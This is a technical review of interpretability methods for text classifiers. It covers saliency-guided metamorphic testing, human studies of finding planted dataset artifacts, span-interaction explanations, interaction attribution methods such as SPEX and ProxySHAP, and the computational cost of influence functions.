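Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use saliency to choose which word to edit in metamorphic testing. This method changes an input in a way that should preserve the answer and reports a failure if the answer changes. They score each word by the effect of masking it, then have a language model remove or soften the highest-scoring word. An inference model checks that the original and edited texts entail each other, and a second check rejects unnatural wording.

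They tested small classifiers on film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. Using saliency to choose which words to edit helped modestly. On average, 4.63% of these edits changed the prediction and passed both checks, compared with 3.91% when the language model edited a randomly chosen word. Rewriting words instead of deleting them made more difference, since deletion produced valid failures only 1.48% of the time.

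When Chen and Besenk deleted the highest-scoring word from film reviews, DistilBERT changed its prediction 17.57% of the time, but the checks filtered out most of these apparent failures, leaving only 1.71%. Masking a word can also change the correct answer, so the 33.3% for "white" could shrink considerably under a similar check.

The filter is also imperfect at detecting changes in meaning. It accepted an edit that turned "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which arguably changes the sentiment. Inference models are known to rely on lexical overlap, and a text with one edited word overlaps almost completely with the original. Human annotators still agreed that the label was unchanged in 94.7% of the sampled edits that passed the inference check.

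The failures suggest that the models use specific words as shortcuts. Removing "(AFP)", a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Removing "bug" from software reports often changed the predicted category, even when the rest of the text clearly described an error. The method doesn't need a validation set built around a suspected artifact. However, it edits individual words, so it would not discover a rule such as lexical overlap.

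### Tracing a shortcut through attention heads

Head-based token attribution, which Eshuijs and colleagues developed in 2025 using planted actors' names, works inside the model. An attention head is a component that copies information from some token positions to others. The method selects heads whose output at the final position strongly favours one label, then divides that output among the input tokens:

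score(i) = Σ aᵢ · dᵢ

The sum runs over the selected heads. For each head, aᵢ is the attention it gives token i, and dᵢ measures how much the information it copies from that token favours one label over the other. For example, a head that gives a name an attention of 0.5, with dᵢ = −2, adds −1 to the name's score.

Eshuijs and colleagues chose this design after tracing how GPT-2 processed the names. They ran GPT-2 on reviews with a random name and inserted the activations that the "bad" actor's name produced along one route, from an early layer to a few late attention heads. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 percentage points, compared with 19.5 when they inserted the name itself. The route accounts for more than half of the shortcut's effect, which is stronger evidence than a heat map alone.

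They also applied the method to reviews without planted names, where it was better than LIME and Integrated Gradients at finding the rating "4/10". The method gave "10" a higher score than "4" because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can only use the full rating once it has processed both numbers. Since the method scores single tokens, the effect of a combination tends to appear at its last token. In "9/10", the highlight might fall on the same "10" with the opposite sign. A developer would still have to change the first number and rerun the model to learn that it makes the difference.

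## Studies with people and human annotations

Han and colleagues compared saliency and influence but left open how users would interpret these explanations and whether seeing them would lead people to trust a model. Few studies have tested this. The most relevant is a small experiment in which Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked people to find planted artifacts. Other researchers have compared explanations with links that human annotators drew between sentences. These comparisons cover many more examples but are weaker evidence about what the model does.

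### Nine students, ten misclassified reviews

Pezeshkpour and colleagues altered IMDB film reviews so that certain words almost determined the label in the training data. For some tasks, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into each positive review that contained a noun phrase. For other tasks, they replaced the names in positive reviews with common first names such as "Emma", or kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. These words did not predict the label in the test reviews, so a model that relied on them made mistakes.

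The participants were nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. Each completed three tasks, each with a different type of artifact and a different explanation method, paired at random. In each task, the student saw explanations for ten reviews the model had misclassified and could type in new text to see how the model responded. The student then named the most likely artifacts and the label that went with each.

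| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Matched to the correct label | Inputs tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples (RelatIF) | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| RelatIF with highlighted words | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The clearest result is that influential examples failed when used alone. The average score was 3.7%, which is what nine people would average if one found a third of the artifacts and the rest found none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that participants mostly gave up early with this method because they had to work out for themselves why a long review was influential. Yet they spent almost as long as they did with Integrated Gradients and tried less than a third as many inputs, which suggests that they had few guesses to test.

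The advantage of training-feature attribution is less certain. It leads Integrated Gradients by 15.4 percentage points, which, with nine people per method, equals about 1.4 people going from finding nothing to finding everything. Random pairing may also have given one method more of the easier artifacts. Participants spent 23% longer with the combined method and tried more inputs, so some of the improvement may come from extra effort.

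The film review study also had no condition without explanations, so some students might have found the artifacts just by reading the errors and querying the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reports an earlier experiment that compared answers before and after explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier that relied on snow, then asked graduate students what it was using. A little less than half mentioned snow before they saw any explanation, and almost all did afterwards.

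Counting how often each word appears in positive and negative reviews might have worked as well. Pezeshkpour and colleagues left out methods that use only the training data because they wanted to test how people trace particular errors. Each adjective originally appeared in only about 100 reviews, half of them positive. If half of the 5,000 training reviews were positive, the researchers added each adjective to roughly 417 more positive reviews. About 90% of the reviews containing it would then be positive, which a count would show.

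For word interactions, the study's main limitation is that every artifact was a single word. The instructions described artifacts as correlations between sentiment and the presence or absence of specific words. A student who sees "cinematic" highlighted in several training reviews has essentially found the answer. The study did not test whether people can recognize lexical overlap when they see a word like "judge" highlighted in both a premise and a hypothesis.

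### Judging a model from its phrases

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018) tested agglomerative contextual decomposition, which builds a tree of phrase scores, by asking people to pick the more accurate of two models based on a few explanations. According to *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), people beat chance on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank only with this method and ordinary contextual decomposition, not with Integrated Gradients. Phrase scores may have helped because they show whether a model handles combinations such as "not bad".

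In the 2018 experiment, people also ranked four kinds of explanation by how much each made them trust a prediction. The researchers used only predictions that the model got right. The ranking therefore cannot show whether the same explanations would make people trust a wrong prediction, which was Jacovi and Goldberg's main concern.

Another approach is to ask people to guess what the model predicted. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), which introduced HEDGE, nine crowd workers did this for 100 film reviews, using highlighted words or phrases of up to five words. They could also see the review itself, so a correct guess might come from reading it rather than from the highlights, especially since sentiment models are usually right.

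### How annotators link two sentences

In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) collected the connections that people consider important in tasks that compare two texts. Their dataset, SpanEx, contains 3,865 text pairs from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that matches claims with evidence from Wikipedia.

For every pair, three trained annotators linked spans of text in one part to spans in the other. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would link "two women" to "two men" and "are running" to "are walking". Inside these phrases, they would also link the smallest meaningful units, such as "running" and "walking". They marked each link as a synonym, an antonym or a hypernym (one span is more general than the other).

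The annotators knew the correct label before they started, and the rules for their links depended on that label. A contradiction needed at least one antonym, and no other label could have any. In an entailment, every part of the hypothesis had to match something equivalent or more specific in the premise. Annotations that broke the rules went back for correction. SpanEx therefore records how people justify an answer they already know, which may differ from how they would reach it.

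Even with these rules, the annotators often chose different links. All three marked exactly the same spans for about 24% of the longer links in SNLI and 11% of the shorter ones. If sharing one word on each side counts as a match, the figures rise to 65% and 20%. Agreement on the type of link was much higher, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.71 and 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement). But kappa was calculated only for links that all three had marked, and the known label had already ruled out some types.

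Ray Choudhury and colleagues then tested whether six BERT and RoBERTa classifiers relied on the same spans as people. They deleted linked spans and measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell, adjusted for the number of words deleted. For comparison, they deleted two random phrases, or one annotated span and a random phrase from the other text.

For short spans, deleting the links most relevant to the label, such as antonyms in contradictions, always had more effect than deleting two random phrases. In five of the six combinations of dataset and label, it also had more effect than deleting one annotated span and a random phrase. Links marked by all three annotators also had more effect on the models. Longer spans in FEVER usually had less effect than the random comparisons, possibly because they contained many unnecessary words.

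Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions are consistent with human reasoning, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that the models use many of the same words as people. Suppose deleting "running" lowers a model's contradiction score by 0.2, deleting "walking" lowers it by 0.3, and deleting both lowers it by 0.5. Deleting this annotated pair has more effect than deleting "walking" and an irrelevant word, which lowers the score by only 0.3. But the second difference for the annotated pair is zero, so the model does not combine the two words.

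### Extracting links with community detection

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also developed a way to extract span links from a model. They select the attention head in the last layer that contributes most to the classification and use its attention weights to build a network linking words in one text to words in the other. The Louvain algorithm then divides the network into groups of strongly connected words (communities). Neighbouring words in the same group form a span, and each span is paired with the group's spans in the other text. A pair's score is the sum of the attention weights between its words.

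Louvain looks for groups with high modularity, which is the share of connection weight inside the groups minus the share expected by chance. Suppose the attention weight is 0.4 between "women" and "men", 0.4 between "running" and "walking", and 0.1 for each of the two other possible connections. Putting each strongly connected pair in its own group places 0.8 of the weight inside groups. Each group has half the connection ends, so the share expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A single group of all four words would have a modularity of 1 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm keeps the two pairs separate.

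This avoids deleting every possible combination of spans, but a high attention weight shows only that information can move between two words, not that their combination changes the output. In tests, keeping only the top three span pairs preserved the models' accuracy much better than keeping random phrases. However, deleting the top pairs had less effect than deleting random phrases, so the models could evidently often reach the same answer without the extracted spans. Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe their success as modest.

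### Tokens, pairs and spans compared

Sun and colleagues compared explanations based on single tokens, token pairs and span pairs, using SpanEx to compare the extracted links directly with human ones. They measured agreement with people, usefulness for predicting the model's output, and simplicity, and ran the two tests of faithfulness, which delete the top tokens or keep only those. They covered twelve cases by combining two datasets, two models and three ways of computing scores (Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients). The table shows in how many cases each type of explanation did best.

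| Test | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the top tokens changes the prediction | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Keeping only the top tokens preserves it | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| The top tokens match those in human links | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| The explanation helps another model predict the output | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| The scores are concentrated on a few items | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The last row includes one tie between single tokens and span pairs. For the row above it, the paper's text reports nine wins for span pairs, but its detailed results show ten.

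Agreement on individual tokens is less impressive than the number of wins suggests. For BERT on SNLI, span pairs based on attention scored 78.3% and random spans scored 77.0%. Random spans score high because the human links cover much of each pair. Span pairs beat their random baseline in seven of the twelve cases, and single tokens did so in two.

A stricter measure is whether an explanation connects the right spans. For BERT on SNLI, attention-based span pairs scored 57.4%, compared with 33.8% for random pairs. On FEVER, the scores were 28.1% and 19.3%. Span pairs scored higher than token pairs in all twelve cases. Community detection therefore recovers some of the connections that people draw, but misses many, particularly in longer texts.

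Sun and colleagues' prediction test used a second model rather than people. They trained it to imitate the first, either with or without explanations in its input. Span pairs improved its F1 score by up to 7.9 points, although single tokens improved it by 8.3 in the same case. With BERT, span pairs gave the best results in five of six cases when symbols marked them inside the text, but in only two when the researchers added them at the end. As with Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights, even a clear improvement would not show that an explanation is faithful.

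The simplicity test used entropy, which is low when a few items have most of the total score. Entropy does not depend on length, so an explanation with one dominant pair of long phrases counts as simpler than one with several equally important words.

Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between faithfulness and agreement with people, because span pairs matched human annotations best but never scored best on the deletion test. However, span pairs scored best most often on the other faithfulness test, so the trade-off appears in only one of the two tests.

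The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this comparison with the same results and adds later studies. In one, the researchers used the three types of explanation to guide a model's written explanations. Token pairs and span pairs improved faithfulness most for natural language inference, while single tokens improved it most for a commonsense task in which comparing the two parts of the input mattered less. This suggests that the best type depends on whether the task requires a comparison.

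In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) gave language models the strongest span links between a claim and its evidence, then asked for a written explanation of why the model was uncertain. Human raters found these explanations more helpful than ones written without the links. To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the ones that changed the model's uncertainty most. The highest correlation was only 0.102, from a version that also steered the model's attention towards the linked spans. Raters found the version without steering more helpful.

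The thesis also describes a fact-checking study in which people decided whether to accept a model's verdict. Some saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, and everyone could open two passages of evidence. Participants used the evidence more than any other source, and 64% opened both passages for every claim. They rated the two kinds of explanation as about equally useful.

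### When a faithful explanation looks wrong

Agreement with people is a poor test of faithfulness when the model makes a mistake that people would not make. In one HANS pair from McCoy and colleagues, the premise is "The judge called the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer called the judge". BERT got every pair of this kind wrong. If it answered "entailment" because of lexical overlap, a faithful explanation would link "judge", "called" and "lawyer" in the premise to the same words in the hypothesis and show that these matches support entailment.

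An annotator who knows the correct answer would explain it by pointing out that the judge and the lawyer have changed places, not by citing the repeated words. An explanation that highlighted the change of roles would agree with the annotator, but it would be false for a model that ignores word order, and it would hide the model's error from a developer.

To save work, Ray Choudhury and colleagues told SpanEx annotators not to link identical words and added those links automatically. SNLI has 17,872 automatic short links and about 10,900 human ones, and FEVER has 37,109 and about 5,800. A faithful explanation of the overlap rule would match none of the human short links, but it could score well in a comparison that includes the automatic ones, even though no person chose those as reasons.

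Editing the input avoids this problem. For example, replacing "lawyer" with "attorney" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap but does not change who called whom. A large drop in BERT's entailment score would be evidence that BERT relied on the repeated word.

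## What each kind of explanation costs to compute

Replacing "lawyer" with "attorney" and checking BERT's new answer takes one forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. Gradient times input takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes the gradients for all the words at once. Interaction scores take far more computation because the number of word combinations grows exponentially with the length of the input. Influence functions also take far more because their computation grows with the size of the model and its training set.

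### Counting model calls

Computing every interaction among n words exactly requires running the model on every subset of them, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes, or 16,384 for 14 words and 1,048,576 for 20. Methods that score only pairs, in only one or two contexts, need far fewer. For 20 words, group ablation takes 191 passes, one for the full input and one for each of the 190 pairs it removes. Archipelago's detection step takes 422. It tests each pair only with all the other words present and with all of them absent, so it can miss an interaction that appears only when some but not all of the other words are present.

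Integrated Hessians replaces these deletions with second derivatives at points between the baseline and the input. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were enough for most problems and none needed more than 300. For a one-layer network, they prove that the number of points grows no faster than the square of β, the sharpness of the SoftPlus curve that replaces ReLU.

Computing word-level scores from second derivatives requires only multiplying the input Hessian by one vector per word at each point. Software can compute these products without writing out the matrix, which is large for text. If each embedding has 768 numbers, 20 words have 15,360, and their Hessian has about 236 million entries. For 20 words and 50 points, the scores require about 1,000 products, each of which takes a few times as much computation as a gradient.

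Janizek and colleagues timed the methods on small networks with 5, 50 and 500 input features, explaining 1,000 inputs each time. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with few features but faster with many. A graphics processor can compute many second derivatives in parallel, while the other methods run the model separately at least once for every pair of features. With 500 features, the researchers could not finish computing the Shapley interaction index, even though they used only 200 random samples to estimate it. They estimated that the full run would take 1,000 hours, or about an hour per input.

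The number of forward passes needed to score every pair of features depends heavily on the sampling method. An input with 500 features has 124,750 pairs. If each sample takes four outputs, 200 samples per pair require about 100 million forward passes. Newer estimators reuse each output for many pairs. For example, the output for a review without "bad" can contribute to the score of every pair in the review.

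### SPEX and sparse interactions

A 1,000-word review contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million groups of three, so even listing the candidates takes a lot of computation. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few groups of words have much effect on the output.

SPEX describes the output with Fourier coefficients. Each group of words S has a coefficient F(S), and the output for an input that keeps only the words in T is

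v(T) = Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(S)

A coefficient is added if T contains an even number of the group's words and subtracted if it contains an odd number. In the toy model, the coefficients are −0.1 for the empty group, −0.3 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.4 for the pair. The output for "not bad" is therefore −0.1 + 0.3 − 0 + 0.4 = 0.6. The pair's second difference is four times its coefficient, or 1.6. In longer inputs, four times a pair's coefficient is the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages the second difference over all contexts with equal weight.

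The algorithm finds the large coefficients in four steps.

1. Run the model on 256 masked inputs that follow a random pattern. The pattern sorts all possible groups of words into 256 bins, and a standard transform of the outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If 100 coefficients are large, about two thirds of them will be the only large one in their bin.
2. Flip a chosen set of words in all 256 inputs, so that kept words become masked and masked words return, and run the model again. A coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of its words. Flipping only "not" reverses the sign for "not" and "bad", while flipping both words does not.
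3. Repeat this with other sets until the sign changes identify the words in each group. The sets come from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals. The standard settings can identify groups of up to five words, and they tolerate some wrong signs for smaller groups.
4. Use three random patterns in total. When one pattern identifies a coefficient, subtract it from the corresponding bins of the other two, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. Stop when no new ones appear.

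The number of sets to flip grows with the logarithm of the input length, so going from 20 words to 1,000 only doubles the number of model calls. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with a DistilBERT classifier. They masked each review at random 10,000 times and measured R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that an explanation predicts.

| Words in the review | Model calls | SPEX | Regression on all pairs | LIME (single words) |
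|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–31 | 21,504 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 128–255 | 31,488–35,328 | 0.82 | not feasible | 0.63 |
| 512–1,013 | 39,168–43,008 | 0.73 | not feasible | 0.61 |

For the longest reviews in the table, SPEX used an average of only 86 coefficients. It doesn't reduce the number of model calls on short inputs, because running the model on every combination of 14 words takes fewer calls than SPEX normally uses. Its advantage was smaller on other tasks. On paragraphs of 256 to 511 words with questions that require counting or arithmetic, SPEX scored 0.48 and the best single-word method scored 0.44. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse.

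The R² values also come from masked inputs, which differ from those in normal use. A random mask keeps each word with probability one half, so almost every masked version of a 300-word review contains between 125 and 175 words. An explanation can predict the model's output on these fragments well without describing how the model processes the whole review. Kang and colleagues partly address this by removing the highest-ranked words from complete inputs. For long inputs, removing the words SPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by single-word methods.

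Random masks are especially bad at detecting a strict overlap rule. Suppose a model adds to its entailment score only if all ten words of a hypothesis match words in the premise. The rule depends on 20 tokens, and a random mask keeps all of them about once in a million tries, so SPEX's samples would almost certainly never include a case where the rule takes effect. A rule that adds to the score for each matched word separately would be much easier to find, because a random mask keeps both copies of a word a quarter of the time.

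SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so it works on closed models that return token probabilities. Kang and colleagues applied it to a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time, and SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. At the standard setting, SPEX needs 27,648 model calls for a 47-word prompt like this one. In a much simpler test on Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers deleted the prompt's final sentence, which raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

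### Proxy models

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls by using a second regularity. When a group of words has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. The researchers measured this on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one word at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting groups also had coefficients among the largest.

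Decision trees suit this structure because they add conditions one at a time. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them from which words are present. Gradient boosting builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An exact formula then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 are usually enough. An optional last step refits the coefficients to the recorded outputs.

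Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n calls. For 100 words, that is 1,329 to 5,315 calls, compared with 31,488 at SPEX's standard setting. In their tests on sentiment and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the calls. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

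Whether ProxySPEX can find an artifact depends on the rule. If a model adds c when "judge" occurs in both sentences, the Fourier coefficients are c/4 for the pair and −c/4 for each word. Neither word has an effect alone, but deleting either one matters when the other is present, so the trees can start from single words and build up to the pair. They can't do this with an XOR rule, because its single-word coefficients are zero. The questions about whether two things are "the same" or "different" require this kind of rule. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do worse when large groups interact but the smaller subsets within them have no effects.

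A fitted tree also has errors, which carry over into the interactions extracted from it. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, a method that can correct for them. It computes the interactions directly from the leaves of the trees. A tree that fits the toy model exactly has four leaves, and their contributions to the second difference are +0.6 for both words, +0.2 for "not" alone, +0.8 for "bad" alone and 0 for neither, which sum to 1.6. Using the leaves is much faster than extracting Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow in proportion to 4ᵈ for a tree of depth d. At depth 10, 4ᵈ is about a million, while the tree has at most 1,024 leaves.

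ProxySHAP corrects the proxy by estimating the interactions in whatever the trees failed to predict and adding them to the scores. This needs no further model calls because it reuses every recorded output for every interaction. But the correction is noisy. For Shapley interactions among k words, the bound on its variance grows with nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of calls, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. When they explained how CLIP matches pictures with captions, the correction made the computation take about ten times as long and did not improve the result.

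Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an estimator that fits a regression to all the interactions. Many of the tabular models tested were boosted trees, which favours a tree-based proxy, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on language models and other networks. Knowing the input's structure can reduce the number of calls needed, as in Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), *TN-SHAP-G*, which approximates Shapley values for molecules with as few as 50 calls.

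### The inverse-Hessian-vector product

The computation for influence functions does not depend on the number of word combinations, but it requires the inverse of the parameter Hessian. BERT has roughly 110 million parameters, so this matrix has about 12 quadrillion entries. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that storing it takes 12 petabytes, which is only one byte per entry.

Researchers need only the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the test loss, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Iterative methods such as LiSSA compute it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, H, without writing out H. They can do each multiplication by measuring how the gradient changes when the parameters move slightly in the direction of the vector, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

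One inverse-Hessian-vector product can be reused for all the training examples, but Grosse and colleagues note that computing it with LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

In 2020, Han and colleagues took about 10 minutes per test input to score 10,000 training examples. At that rate, ranking the examples for their 80 test inputs takes about 13 hours, and the three extra rankings per input in their word-deletion test take another 40 hours. In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported about 5 minutes per test input for the top five layers of BERT, under 0.01 seconds for the last layer alone, and under 0.0001 seconds for similarity between features.

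Computing influence through the last layer alone is much faster because a two-label BERT classifier has only about 1,500 parameters there. Their Hessian is small enough to invert once and store. Each training example's gradient is a product of its stored features and prediction error, so computing it takes no new pass through the network. However, the score leaves out how an example changed the features themselves.

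### Influence at the scale of language models

EK-FAC, the Kronecker-factored method that Grosse and colleagues use, replaces the iterative solution with a reusable approximation of the curvature. Fitting the approximation takes a lot of computation but is done only once per model, and each new query then takes a few matrix multiplications. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores M/P + P/M + 1 extra numbers per weight, which is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 if P is four times M.

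Once this step is handled, computing the training gradients becomes the bottleneck. Computing a gradient for every sequence in a language model's training data costs about as much as training the model, which Grosse and colleagues estimate at millions of dollars. A simple implementation would repeat this computation for every query.

One remedy is to keep only the 10,000 training sequences that share the most distinctive words with the query. This would work poorly for finding abstract artifacts. The training pair in which both sentences are "Because you're having fun" shares no words with the HANS pair about the manager and the secretary, so the filter would discard the example that exposed the overlap.

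Their other remedy, query batching, has no such bias. It computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries. To fit the queries in memory, Grosse and colleagues multiply each query's gradient by the inverse curvature and store a compressed version of the result. A rank-32 approximation hardly changed the influence scores, and for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces a million numbers with 64,000. Hundreds of queries can then share a single pass over the data. The researchers still searched only part of the training data and left out the attention layers.

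One can instead compress the training gradients and store them for future queries. A full gradient for BERT takes about 440 megabytes, so 10,000 of them take about 4.4 terabytes. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) describes several ways to shrink them. TRAK projects each gradient onto random directions, which approximately preserves dot products. LoGra and TrackStar compress the rows and columns of each layer's gradient matrix separately, and LoRIF then stores only low-rank factors of the result. If LoGra reduces a million-number matrix to 32 × 32, it keeps 1,024 numbers, and a rank-1 factorization of the smaller matrix needs only 64. Each training example still requires computing one gradient, from the large model or from a smaller model that stands in for it.

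Kachler and colleagues avoid computing most of those gradients by training a small text encoder to approximate influence rankings. They first compute cosines between the gradients for a sample of training examples and queries, using only the model's LoRA weights. They then train the encoder so that the cosine between its embeddings of two texts reproduces these scores. Each remaining training example then needs one encoder pass, and a new query needs one pass and a series of cosine calculations.

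The method, Influcoder, was tested on finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations, using a language model with one billion parameters. The last column shows how well each ranking places the toxic examples near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order would score below 0.01.

| Method | Seconds | One-off setup, in seconds | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS (cosine between LoRA gradients) | 4,801 | none | 0.659 |
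| GradSim (gradient similarity) | 1,373 | none | 0.631 |
| RepSim (similarity of internal states) | 230 | none | 0.404 |
| Encoder without influence training | 126 | none | 0.544 |
| Influcoder | 126 | 247 | 0.646 |

Including setup, Influcoder took less than a tenth as long as LESS and ranked the examples almost as well. In a separate comparison on a four-billion-parameter model, it was 35 times as fast as LoGra, and 18 times as fast as LoGra run on a smaller stand-in model. Counting setup, Influcoder took less total time than LoGra on the stand-in once there were more than 25,000 examples.

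However, the encoder learns to imitate gradient cosines computed without a Hessian, so it can be no more faithful than they are. Its accuracy also drops sharply on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. A developer would probably have to repeat the setup for a new dataset.

### Adding words and combinations to influence scores

Finding the important words inside training examples requires little computation beyond the ranking. If the ten highest-ranked examples have 30 words each, masking each word takes about 300 extra gradients, compared with 10,000 for the ranking.

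Tracing a word interaction to training data by applying the chain rule to its interaction score would not take much more computation than an ordinary influence ranking. The second difference for "not bad" combines four outputs, so its gradient takes four backward passes instead of one. The inverse-Hessian-vector product and the comparison with the training gradients stay the same. The amount of computation is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of such experiments.

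Measuring how training examples combine takes much more computation. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, treating each image as a feature that could be present or absent, so each "model call" requires training a new classifier. They used 300,000 classifiers that other researchers had already trained, each on a random half of the images. They found pairs of near-duplicate images whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The MNLI pairs that support the overlap rule probably behave the same way, but checking one suspected artifact would not justify 300,000 training runs.

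The table compares the main methods for an input of n words. For the influence methods, the compute per prediction covers ranking the whole training set.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per prediction | One-off cost | Information about word interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | gradients | one forward and one backward pass | none | none separately, since word scores absorb them |
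| Integrated Hessians | second derivatives | n Hessian products at each of about 50 to 300 points | none | a score for every pair |
| All subsets | outputs | 2ⁿ forward passes | none | every interaction, for the chosen baseline |
| SPEX | outputs | about 16,000 to 43,000 forward passes | none | the strongest groups of up to five words |
| ProxySPEX | outputs | 2 to 8 times n log₂ n forward passes, plus fitting trees | none | strong groups that contain smaller strong groups |
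| ProxySHAP | outputs | a chosen number of forward passes, plus fitting trees | none | Shapley, Banzhaf and related scores |
| Influence function with LiSSA | parameters and training data | up to thousands of Hessian products, plus one gradient per training example | none | indirect, through patterns that influential examples share |
| Last-layer influence | features and training labels | under 0.01 seconds for BERT | one pass over the training data | indirect, and only through existing features |
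| EK-FAC with query batching | parameters and training data | a few matrix multiplications and a share of one pass over the training data | fitting the curvature | indirect |
| Stored low-rank gradients | parameters and training data | one gradient and a search of the stored ones | one gradient per training example | indirect |
| Influcoder | parameters for the setup, then only text | one encoder pass and a search of the stored embeddings | gradients for a sample, training the encoder, and one encoder pass per training example | indirect, and only as far as the encoder imitates the gradients |
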